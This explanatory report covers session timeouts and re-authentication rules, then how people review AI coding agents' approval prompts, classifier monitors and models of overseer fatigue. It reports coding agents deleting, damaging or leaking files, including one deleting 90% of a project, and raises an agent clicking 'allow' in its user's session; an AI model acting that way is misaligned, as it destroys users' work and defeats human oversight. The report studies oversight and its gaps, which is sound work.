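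The new login may not shut the thief out. NIST lets services extend a session when the user re-authenticates, but does not require them to replace the session secret. If a service keeps the old secret, the clerk's new login also extends the life of the stolen copy. If the service replaces the secret but the malware is still on her computer, it can copy the new one.

By the same arithmetic, the case for limiting very long sessions is much stronger. A token stolen at a random point in a 90-day session works for another 45 days on average, while one stolen from a 24-hour session works for 12 hours. That reduction requires one login a day. Shortening sessions from 60 minutes to 15 cuts the average by only 22.5 minutes and adds 24 logins a day.

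A more direct remedy is a device-bound session, which makes a stolen cookie useless on another computer. The clerk's computer holds a cryptographic key, ideally in protected storage that malware cannot read, and must prove to the service that it has the key. NIST permits longer sessions when services use such methods. Neither these methods nor asking the clerk to log in again stops malware from acting through her own browser while she is logged in.

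Services can also monitor a session for signs of fraud and, if they find any, demand a new login or end the session. The clerk then gets a prompt because something has changed rather than because an hour has passed. This works only if the service notices the thief, whereas a time limit applies even if the thief goes unnoticed.

### A stolen password and a departed employee

Logging a user out sooner doesn't stop a thief who has the user's password. The thief can start a separate session and log in again whenever it ends.

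Limiting how long a login lasts has some value when the account also requires approval on a phone. Each time the user mistakenly approves a thief's login, the thief gets one session and needs another mistake to get the next. A single mistake could give the thief three months of access under a 90-day limit, compared with one day under a daily limit. The daily limit also gives the user more genuine requests to approve, which may make the next mistake more likely.

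Once the employer learns of the theft, it needs to change the password and end every open session, because changing the password alone can leave the thief logged in. Microsoft says a password change revokes the user's sessions by default in Entra ID, its login service, which many employers use.

Similarly, an employee who has left still knows their password and can answer a login prompt as easily as before, as long as the account works. Disabling the account stops them, and in Microsoft's system this also revokes their sessions.

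However, revocation can leave some access in place. When one login opens several websites, each site runs its own session, and NIST points out that ending one does not end the others. A former employee could therefore stay logged in to a supplier's portal after losing access to the company's own systems. Access tokens can also remain valid long after a session ends, and Microsoft warns that browser cookies may stay usable until the associated tokens expire. A time limit eventually ends access that an administrator has overlooked.

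### NIST and Microsoft on how often to ask

The 2025 edition of NIST's guidelines sorts logins into three levels of assurance. Level 1 accepts a password alone. Level 2 requires two kinds of proof. Level 3 requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device and that resists phishing. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets these time limits:

| Level | Overall timeout | Inactivity timeout |
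|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
| 2 | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| 3 | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended |

Every service must set some overall timeout, but the only compulsory figure in the table is 12 hours at level 3. After an idle timeout, someone at level 2 may resume the session with just a password or a fingerprint, while someone at level 3 must repeat the full login.

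NIST says that the right limit depends on the assurance level, the surroundings, the kind of device and whether the employer manages it. These are sensible reasons to vary the limit, but they don't explain why the limit at level 2 is 24 hours rather than 12 or 48. NIST gives no measurements of how long people leave sessions unattended or how quickly thieves use stolen ones.

A short session limit also doesn't guarantee that the user has to log in again. When a website's session expires, the site may request confirmation from the central login server, which can give it without prompting the user if its own session is still running. NIST lets the website's operator decide whether that is good enough. An employer could therefore set an hourly limit on its payroll site without ever confirming that the clerk is still at her desk.

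By default, Microsoft waits 90 days before asking a user to log in again, as long as the security of the session has not changed. A password change, a disabled account or a device that no longer meets the employer's rules ends the session early. Microsoft's reason for the long interval is that people who habitually enter passwords without thinking "might unintentionally provide them to malicious prompts". It doesn't cite a study for this or explain why it chose 90 days.

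Employers can choose a shorter interval, but it works as an overall timeout, so it interrupts people even while they are working. In one Microsoft example, an employee with a one-hour limit has to log in again after working on the same document for an hour. Employers can also require a login "every time" for a sensitive action, such as taking on administrator powers, although the system allows for five minutes of clock error and so won't prompt more than once every five minutes. Microsoft advises employers to limit the number of applications that use this setting, because too many prompts could cause MFA fatigue and make phishing easier.

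### European payment rules

The European Union allows much longer intervals for checking a bank balance. Its 2015 payments directive requires strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof, whenever a customer accesses a payment account online. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) made exceptions for low-risk actions. Banks could let customers see their balance and recent transactions without strong authentication if they required it at the first access and at least every 90 days afterwards.

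The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted these rules, made the exemption because it thought that requiring authentication at every access would make account information services commercially unviable. These services are apps that collect a customer's balances from several banks. The concern about viability doesn't explain why the EBA chose 90 days.

Some banks asked customers to authenticate every 90 days, others more often, and some at every access. A customer with accounts at four banks would log in about 16 times a year even if all four used the full 90 days. The EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) proposed extending the interval to 180 days and forbidding banks from asking more often when customers use an account information service. Banks may still require authentication sooner if they have documented reasons to suspect fraud. The change applied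 from 25 July 2023, according to Financial Institutions News' *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022).

Trade associations for these services told the EBA that their members were losing many customers at each renewal. One put the loss at 20% to 40%, and another at up to 50%. Losing 20% to 40% four times a year would leave 13% to 41% of the original customers. But the associations wanted the rule relaxed, and other respondents argued that customers were leaving because they no longer wanted the apps. For those customers, the prompt may have been useful because it cut off an app they had forgotten could see their bank account.

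There was less evidence on fraud. The EBA described the added risk of moving to 180 days as "insignificant" but gave no figure. Its advisory group of banking stakeholders objected that it had not presented concrete evidence that the change was needed. ETPPA, a trade body that supported longer intervals, said in its *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper* that it knew of no fraud case that had occurred because a bank skipped strong authentication when someone only viewed an account. This is somewhat reassuring, but a criminal could use what they saw to make a later scam more convincing, possibly without anyone tracing the loss back to the viewing.

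The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 3.8.2022* (2022), which enacted the change, gives commercial reasons for the 180-day interval. The Commission argued that renewing authentication every 90 days could cause friction for customers and keep account information services from reaching them, and that applying the same interval to customers who go directly to their bank puts all providers on an equal footing. The EU has since agreed on replacement payment rules, which Clifford Chance expects to apply from the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026).

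For small payments, the EU limits how much a thief can spend rather than how long a session lasts. An online payment of up to €30 can go through without strong authentication until earlier payments total €100 or number five. Contactless payments are limited to €50 each, according to the EBA's *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS*, with a running total of €150 or a count of five. The EBA has clarified that a payment provider applies either the total or the count, not both. If the provider uses the count, a thief could make five contactless payments of €50, spending €250.

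Requiring authentication after a set amount of spending suits the threat better than requiring it after a set time, because a thief can spend no more with a card its owner hasn't used all week than with one used an hour ago. The Commission says small payments are exempt because they are low-risk and convenient, and it sets stricter limits online because the buyer is not physically present.

Only one of the exemptions depends directly on measured fraud. A payment provider may skip strong authentication for a larger online payment that its software rates as low-risk, up to a maximum that depends on the provider's fraud rate. If fraud rises, the provider has to authenticate more payments. The 180-day interval and the NIST and Microsoft time limits have no similar adjustment.

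### Where frequent logins make sense

Shared workstations are the clearest case for requiring new logins. On a hospital ward, the next person to use a computer is usually allowed to use it, but not under a colleague's name. A device check cannot tell the two people apart because both are using the same approved device. Each change of user needs a new login, and the hospital has to make that login fast or staff will keep sharing sessions. Requiring logins on a timer works poorly because two nurses can swap places in ten seconds. Microsoft lists shared computers, and personal ones that the employer doesn't manage, as situations where an employer might restrict sessions.

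Sensitive actions also justify a fresh login. In a separate article, Microsoft recommends its "every time" setting for sensitive applications and administrator powers, partly to reduce the risk from stolen tokens. When the action itself triggers the login, the thief's usable interval in the formula falls to zero, however recently the clerk logged in. The requirement also adds no logins on days when she doesn't perform that action.

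Some employers have no choice but to ask for extra logins. Tenable's *Ensure sign-in frequency for Intune Enrollment is set to 'Every time'* reproduces a security benchmark that calls for a fresh login whenever someone registers a new device with the employer. This is meant to stop an intruder with stolen credentials from registering their own device and using it to keep their access. People rarely register devices, so the rule adds few logins.

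Other login requirements exist more to meet a number in a standard than to counter a threat. The re-authentication rule in FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, refers companies to NIST's limits. The copy of the rule in Cloudaware's *IA-11 Re-authentication* gives the level 2 limits as 12 hours, or 30 minutes of inactivity. These come from the previous edition of NIST's guidelines, and NIST has since doubled both. A company that follows the older limits will interrupt its staff more often than NIST now recommends, but it may have to follow them if its auditor uses the same text.

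### Do routine logins train people to answer false ones?

Microsoft's argument for long sessions is plausible. People who type a password many times a day learn to do it without checking the page, which makes them easier to fool with a forged page. People logged in by rote in both the NIST diaries and the experiment with bank customers, but neither study can show that more logins make the problem worse.

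Snyder, Kanich and Reiter tested whether asking people to log in more often improves security. They had volunteers on a university campus install a browser extension that recorded when they typed passwords and shortened sessions for some of them. After two months, the researchers sent everyone a simulated phishing attack. About 39% fell for it, and how often people logged in made no noticeable difference.

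This counts against the claim but doesn't refute it. The researchers had trouble recruiting, and a small study can miss a moderate effect. All the volunteers had also been typing passwords for years. If the habit forms early and then levels off, as habituation usually does, two months of extra logins would add little to it. By the same reasoning, cutting logins from 32 a day to eight might not make an employer's staff noticeably more careful.

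A much larger reduction in logins could still help, because it would make each prompt more surprising. Suppose an employee sees one forged prompt a month. With 32 genuine logins on each of 20 working days, about one prompt in 640 is forged. With eight a day, it is one in 161. With one genuine login every 90 days, three out of four prompts are forged, and the employee has good reason to suspect any of them. If expectation drives habituation, as some laboratory evidence suggests, people should look harder at a prompt they rarely see. But they would also have less practice at recognising the genuine page, and no study described here has tested intervals that long.

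The danger also depends on what people use to log in. A thief can reuse a password typed into a forged page, but a phishing-resistant key works only on the genuine site, even if its owner responds by reflex. NIST requires such keys at level 3, where its sessions are shortest. At level 2, an employer may let people resume an idle session with a password alone, so the login they repeat most often can be the easiest for a forged page to imitate.

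## How carefully do people review the requests of AI agents?

A phishing-resistant key protects people even when they log in by reflex, but an AI agent's approval prompt has no equivalent safeguard. If an accounts clerk clicks "allow" without reading the request, the agent sends an email or deletes a folder without anyone having considered whether it should.

Most of the evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents write, run and correct software, often on the programmer's own computer and with the programmer's access to files, so a wrong approval can destroy work or leak passwords.

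### What a prompt displays

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files, but not before reading them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Codex edits files in the project folder without approval but asks before some other actions. The number of prompts therefore depends on the product as well as the task.

A typical prompt shows a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer what to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word with another in a single file. Codex asked permission to run a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. One option was to approve the script and never be asked again about `sed -i`, which can edit any file the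 user can edit.

Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues point out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. A programmer can read the prompt carefully and still not know what the command will do. Even so, most approval prompts in commercial agents consist of a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

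A session can produce hundreds of permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Some products ask less often because they let commands run freely inside a sandbox, which limits what the commands can reach. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, so a session that would have had 200 prompts would still have 32.

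### Approving 97% of requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

If most of an agent's requests are safe, the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully a user reviews them. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all five dangerous requests or none of them.

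Anthropic's replacement for human review approves even more. It is a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% of prompts is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but agents may have started making more sensible requests, or the users who refused most often may have moved to other settings.

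Users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts, so they don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. They reject shell commands much less often, but this gap doesn't prove that they neglect the commands. A plan is usually easier to read, and rejecting one is a natural way to ask for changes.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched them off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

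These users notice the prompts but have decided that they are not worth the interruption, much as hospital staff did when they covered the logout sensors with cups. This is better evidence for a compliance budget than for habituation. The 62% also includes people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command, which may have been sensible.

People who switch off prompts may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of checking every step. That can suit a long programming task, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

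### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To test whether people catch a request they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

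Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
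| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the classifier would have achieved very little. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the testers, 110 would have got through instead of 116. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands also looked less dangerous to people.

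This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, because testers should have refused every one of these commands. But it doesn't show why people approved them. A tester could have clicked without reading, read the command without understanding it, or understood it and not cared.

The testers may not have cared, since they had no files of their own to lose. People who know they are in a test environment may reasonably assume that a destructive command will do no harm. Programmers say they apply the same reasoning at work. When Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes artificial tasks as a common weakness in controlled research on human oversight.

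The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected ordinary commands in this experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but make the agent useless. Anthropic also doesn't say who decided which commands were clearly dangerous. If that person also helped write the classifier's rules, the classifier had an advantage.

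Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It announced in the same article that the classifier would replace prompts as the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The developer Simon Willison discussed the article the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepted that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

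Despite its headline comparison, the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In an earlier article, it conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because the comparison included only flagged sessions.

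### After fifty prompts

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. The comparison is fair only if Anthropic chose at random when each tester would see the command and how long each session would last, and it doesn't say whether it did.

Without random assignment, differences between testers could account for the whole decline. Suppose that careful testers always refuse 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always refuse 5%. If 48% of the people tested early were careful, that group would refuse

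0.48 × 30% + 0.52 × 5% = 17%

If the careful testers read so slowly that none reached the fiftieth prompt, the people tested late would refuse 5%. These figures would match Anthropic's even though nobody had become less careful.

Even if repetition caused the entire decline, it would account for only a small part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 95% later. They may have arrived with a habit formed in earlier work with agents, or they may have lacked the knowledge or motive to check commands at all. By contrast, the students in the app-store experiment refused most risky apps at the start, so the decline was most of the problem there.

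People can do far better than Anthropic's testers under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They blocked about 60% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

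One of the seven unrequested actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 participants, 30 allowed it, and they may have found it helpful. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and by the study's standard, participants should have refused 39% of them. The share of risky requests was similar in the app-store experiment, where people also refused most of them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. This fits the theory that people pay less attention when they don't expect to find anything, but the three studies differ in their participants, tasks and risks. Yan's participants spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions, so the study can't show how they would have behaved after fifty decisions.

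None of these experiments required people to prove their identity, but a fingerprint check before each approval would not have made the dangerous command easier to recognise.

### Reviewing the agent's code

Programmers also review the code that agents produce. The agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project, and a person approves it, asks for changes or only comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

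The reviewers approved more often as they gained experience, from 27.9% of the time in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of people's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over a long period. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code per review, down from 1.01 to 0.79. Those who had become much more approving cut back the most.

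Some simple explanations don't fit. The pull requests did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. When Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the calendar date, experience predicted approvals and the date hardly mattered. This result is fragile because a typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, and experience and date necessarily increase together.

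The main rival explanation is that the agents improved. The companies behind the study's four main agents all updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They still favour habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

The argument assumes that reviewers who comment less are inspecting the code less carefully. But even careful reviewers have less to comment on when the code is better, so improving agents would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the question because it includes the time a pull request spent waiting for someone to open it. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving experienced and new reviewers the same faulty code and counting how many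 faults each group found.

These reviewers also approved fewer than half of the pull requests, even at the end. Reviewing approval prompts is a different task. The prompts can arrive seconds apart in the middle of other work, which should speed up habituation.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its requests for approval as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

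Developers who knew about the risks tended to review requests less carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but that may not fully explain the difference.

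### What practitioners report about themselves

To learn how people respond to prompts, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third (34%) said they had become less careful over time.

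The interviews are more useful for finding out why. One person said the agent kept asking for similar permissions, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another found manual approval exhausting, which sounds like security fatigue. A third objected to the time prompts take, complaining that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A fourth often approved requests without much thought to meet a deadline. All four reasons could lead to the same click, but only the first resembles habituation, and even that person described a change in attitude more than a failure to notice.

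Experience did not always make people less careful. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Respondents also said they adjusted their attention to the risk, and 77% said they checked requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. Skimming is reasonable if people reliably slow down for dangerous requests. Anthropic's experiment suggests that they often don't, although its testers had less reason to slow down than people working on their own files.

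Salerno and colleagues think the figure of 34% who said they had become less careful is probably too low, because it relies on people's own reports. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

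Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden faults. Participants often missed these faults while feeling highly confident in the result. Some checked the code with general tests that could not expose the fault, and some saw evidence of the fault but misread it. Reviewers can therefore miss faults even when they make an effort, and people who sincerely say they read requests carefully may still miss a dangerous one.

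### When agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that would let them do so. In 158 of these, real users had suffered confirmed harm. Where the reports indicated whether the damage could be undone, it was permanent in 40% of cases.

Human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a sound decision. Six reports fell into both groups.

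The 80 cases illustrate what can happen when people switch prompts off, but not when they stop reading them. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its protection against deleting files so that it could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues attribute such choices to decision fatigue caused by hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't establish that cause, and the Cursor user's stated purpose was simply to remove the duplicates.

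The collection also can't show how risky automatic approval is. Millions of people use coding agents, and those whose agents worked safely with prompts off had no incident to report. People also don't usually post about dangerous commands that they read and refused. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often automatic approval or manual review fails.

Habituation is hard to find in these reports. Zhong and colleagues had one category for actions that went ahead automatically and another for uninformative prompts, but none for people who saw a clear warning and approved it by reflex. Such cases may be common but rarely reported, since few people would volunteer that they had clicked "allow" on a command that would clearly delete their files. The 31 cases with uninformative prompts point to a different problem, because reading those prompts more carefully might not have saved the files.

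## How often can an AI agent's overseer be asked to re-authenticate?

If an accounts clerk had to touch a fingerprint reader before each of her AI agent's actions, her employer could be fairly sure she was at her desk, but not that she had read the requests. No published study seems to have measured how overseers respond when an agent repeatedly makes them authenticate. The best available guide is research on approval prompts that take only a click. It gives some support for asking overseers about a small, well-chosen share of an agent's actions, but doesn't establish how small that share should be.

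### What a fingerprint adds to a click

A click on "allow" doesn't show who clicked. It could have been a colleague at the clerk's desk, or the agent itself if it controls the mouse in her session. Step-up authentication can rule out both if it requires something that neither can supply.

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, distinguishes two checks. User presence means someone responded, for instance by touching a hardware key. User verification means the person also gave a fingerprint, a PIN or something similar. Cappalli (2025), an editor of the standard, said in an online discussion that WebAuthn does not allow silent logins. The agent therefore can't log in without anyone noticing, but a colleague could touch a key the clerk left plugged in.

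NIST calls this kind of confirmation "authentication intent" and describes it as a defence against malware that would use someone's login device without their knowledge. The same defence applies to agents, because they run where such malware would, but it works only if the agent can't reach the second factor. If the clerk's six-digit codes come from a program on the same computer, an agent that can read the program's secret can produce its own codes.

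Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that such independence is necessary but not sufficient, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen describes accurately. The fingerprint doesn't show that she understood the request either. Cappalli answered "No, it does not" when asked whether user verification lets people be sure what they are authenticating and to whom.

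A login can also cover more than the request that prompted it. In the step-up exchange described earlier, a service that accepts logins up to five minutes old will accept everything the agent sends in those five minutes. A person might make one or two payments in that time, but an agent could make dozens. Unless the software ties each login to a single action, counting logins underestimates how much the clerk has authorised.

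Requiring a fingerprint could make the overseer more careful, because scanning it takes a few seconds and marks the request as important. It could also draw her attention away from the screen and to the fingerprint reader. Mare and colleagues found failure rates of 3% to 12% for many types of authentication. At those rates, 300 fingerprint checks a day would mean 9 to 36 rejected scans, and getting the reader to work could easily become her main concern.

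Experiments on agent approvals have not tested how often an overseer can be asked to re-authenticate, and most have been too short to reveal the effects of repetition. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, to compare four ways of displaying a request. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gave 16 people nine tasks with two permission systems, and Yan's participants each faced 18 actions. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers followed people past 50 prompts, but each prompt required only a click.

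### A reviewer who wears out

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled an overseer who becomes less reliable after reviewing too many requests. If *n* is the number of requests reviewed so far and *C* is the overseer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous request is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The overseer catches every dangerous request up to request *C*, its capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the overseer's chance of catching a dangerous request would be 50% at the fiftieth request and 20% from the sixty-fifth on.

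Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. He labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 harmful enough to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A filter gave each action a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the overseer, and the others ran automatically. A dangerous action could get through if the filter didn't send it to the overseer or if the overseer wrongly approved it.

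Turan penalized one missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, so asking a perfectly reliable overseer about almost everything gave the lowest penalty. When the overseer could wear out, the safest policy was to ask about less.

| Overseer's capacity | Safest share to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
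|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These shares amount to 80 or 90 requests, far more than the overseer's capacity. With a capacity of 10, reliability reaches its floor at the fiftieth request, but the safest policy is to continue to 80 because a worn-out overseer still catches one in five dangerous actions, while none are caught if they run automatically. An employer who knew an overseer's capacity therefore could not simply use it as the daily limit on requests.

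Asking less often helps only if the filter is good at choosing what to ask about. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list and the filter picks 80 of the 125 at random, an overseer with a capacity of 10 would catch about 32% of the dangerous actions, compared with 39% when asked about all 125. Under the model, dropping requests at random always loses more than it gains, because each extra request still has at least a 20% chance of catching something.

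The order of requests also matters. In Turan's results, an overseer with a capacity of 10 who reviews everything catches only 31% of dangerous actions, not 39%. This suggests that the dangerous actions in his data tend to come late in the list, when the overseer is least reliable.

Turan says that the benefit of asking less follows from the decline he assumed and is not a finding about real people, and he proposes a study to fit the curve to human reviewers. He also acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so the model's starting reliability of 100% is very optimistic. The model's overseer also never recovers, whereas people in the brain-scanner experiment regained about half of their lost attention overnight.

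The actions are also unusual in that two-thirds of them count as dangerous, compared with perhaps a fraction of one percent in ordinary use. The labels are one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. An overseer's reliability therefore depends partly on whose definition of danger the employer uses.

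The closest thing to a measured curve comes from Yu and colleagues' data on programmers who reviewed agents' code on GitHub. Approvals stayed roughly level through the first four-tenths of each person's reviews, then climbed unevenly. The share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% in the first tenth to 5.6% in the last. A level stretch followed by a change is roughly the shape Turan assumed. But the data track approvals rather than missed faults, and approvals may have risen because the agents improved. A tenth could also be two reviews or twenty, depending on how many the person did, so the results don't give a number for *C*.

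### Three hundred requests or thirty

Anthropic's experiment measured refusal rates of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which can replace the rates Turan assumed. Suppose the clerk's agent performs 300 actions a day, and one of them, chosen at random, is dangerous. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the clerk's chance of refusing it drops once, from 17% to 5%, after the fiftieth request.

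If the agent asks about every action, her chance of stopping the dangerous one is

(50 × 17% + 250 × 5%) / 300 = 7%

If a filter selects only 30 actions for her to review, she never reaches the fiftieth request and refuses the dangerous one 17% of the time, provided the filter passes it on. Let *q* be the chance that it does. The filter does better than asking about everything when

17% × *q* > 7%

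which means *q* must be more than about 41%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of requests.

| Requests a day | Chance she refuses the dangerous one if she sees it | How often the filter must pass it on to do better than asking about everything | How often a random choice would pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% | More than 41% | 10% |
| 50 | 17% | More than 41% | 17% |
| 100 | 11% | More than 64% | 33% |
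| 150 | 9% | More than 78% | 50% |
| 300 | 7% | Not applicable | 100% |

The assumption of a single drop in her chance of refusal makes 30 and 50 requests look equally good. If that chance instead fell steadily from 17% at the first request to 5% at the fiftieth, it would average about 13% over 30 requests, 11% over 50 and 6% over all 300. A filter that selected 30 requests would then have to send her the dangerous action more than 45% of the time, so the threshold hardly changes.

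Some filters probably meet this standard for obvious dangers. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. But in Turan's collection of ambiguous and disguised actions, the filter could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one. A filter that reliably detects an attempt to delete a whole folder might still miss a harmful change to a supplier's bank details.

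What happens after the filter flags an action matters even more. If the filter flagged 89% of dangerous actions, it would stop all of those by blocking them, but the clerk would stop only 15% of dangerous actions (0.89 × 17%) if each decision were left to her. Anthropic's product blocks the action first, and the agent then usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The product returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Even with this design, an overseer who approves by reflex can let through much of what the filter flagged.

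The example also assumes that repetition caused the testers' decline, which the experiment couldn't establish. If each person's refusal rate stays the same all day, asking the clerk less often won't make her more careful, and she won't get the chance to refuse the dangerous actions that the filter misses. Asking her about every action would then stop more dangerous ones than asking about any imperfect selection.

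It would also take much more of her time. At ten seconds each, 300 step-ups take 50 minutes a day and 30 take five minutes, not counting the time to read the requests. Even a filter that only matched the 7% catch rate would save her 45 minutes a day. But in every version of this example, the clerk approves the dangerous action at least 83% of the time, so an employer shouldn't rely on her approval alone to prevent serious harm.

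### When a dangerous request is rare

Asking less often may not help if hardly any of the requests are dangerous, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it with searches of images in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

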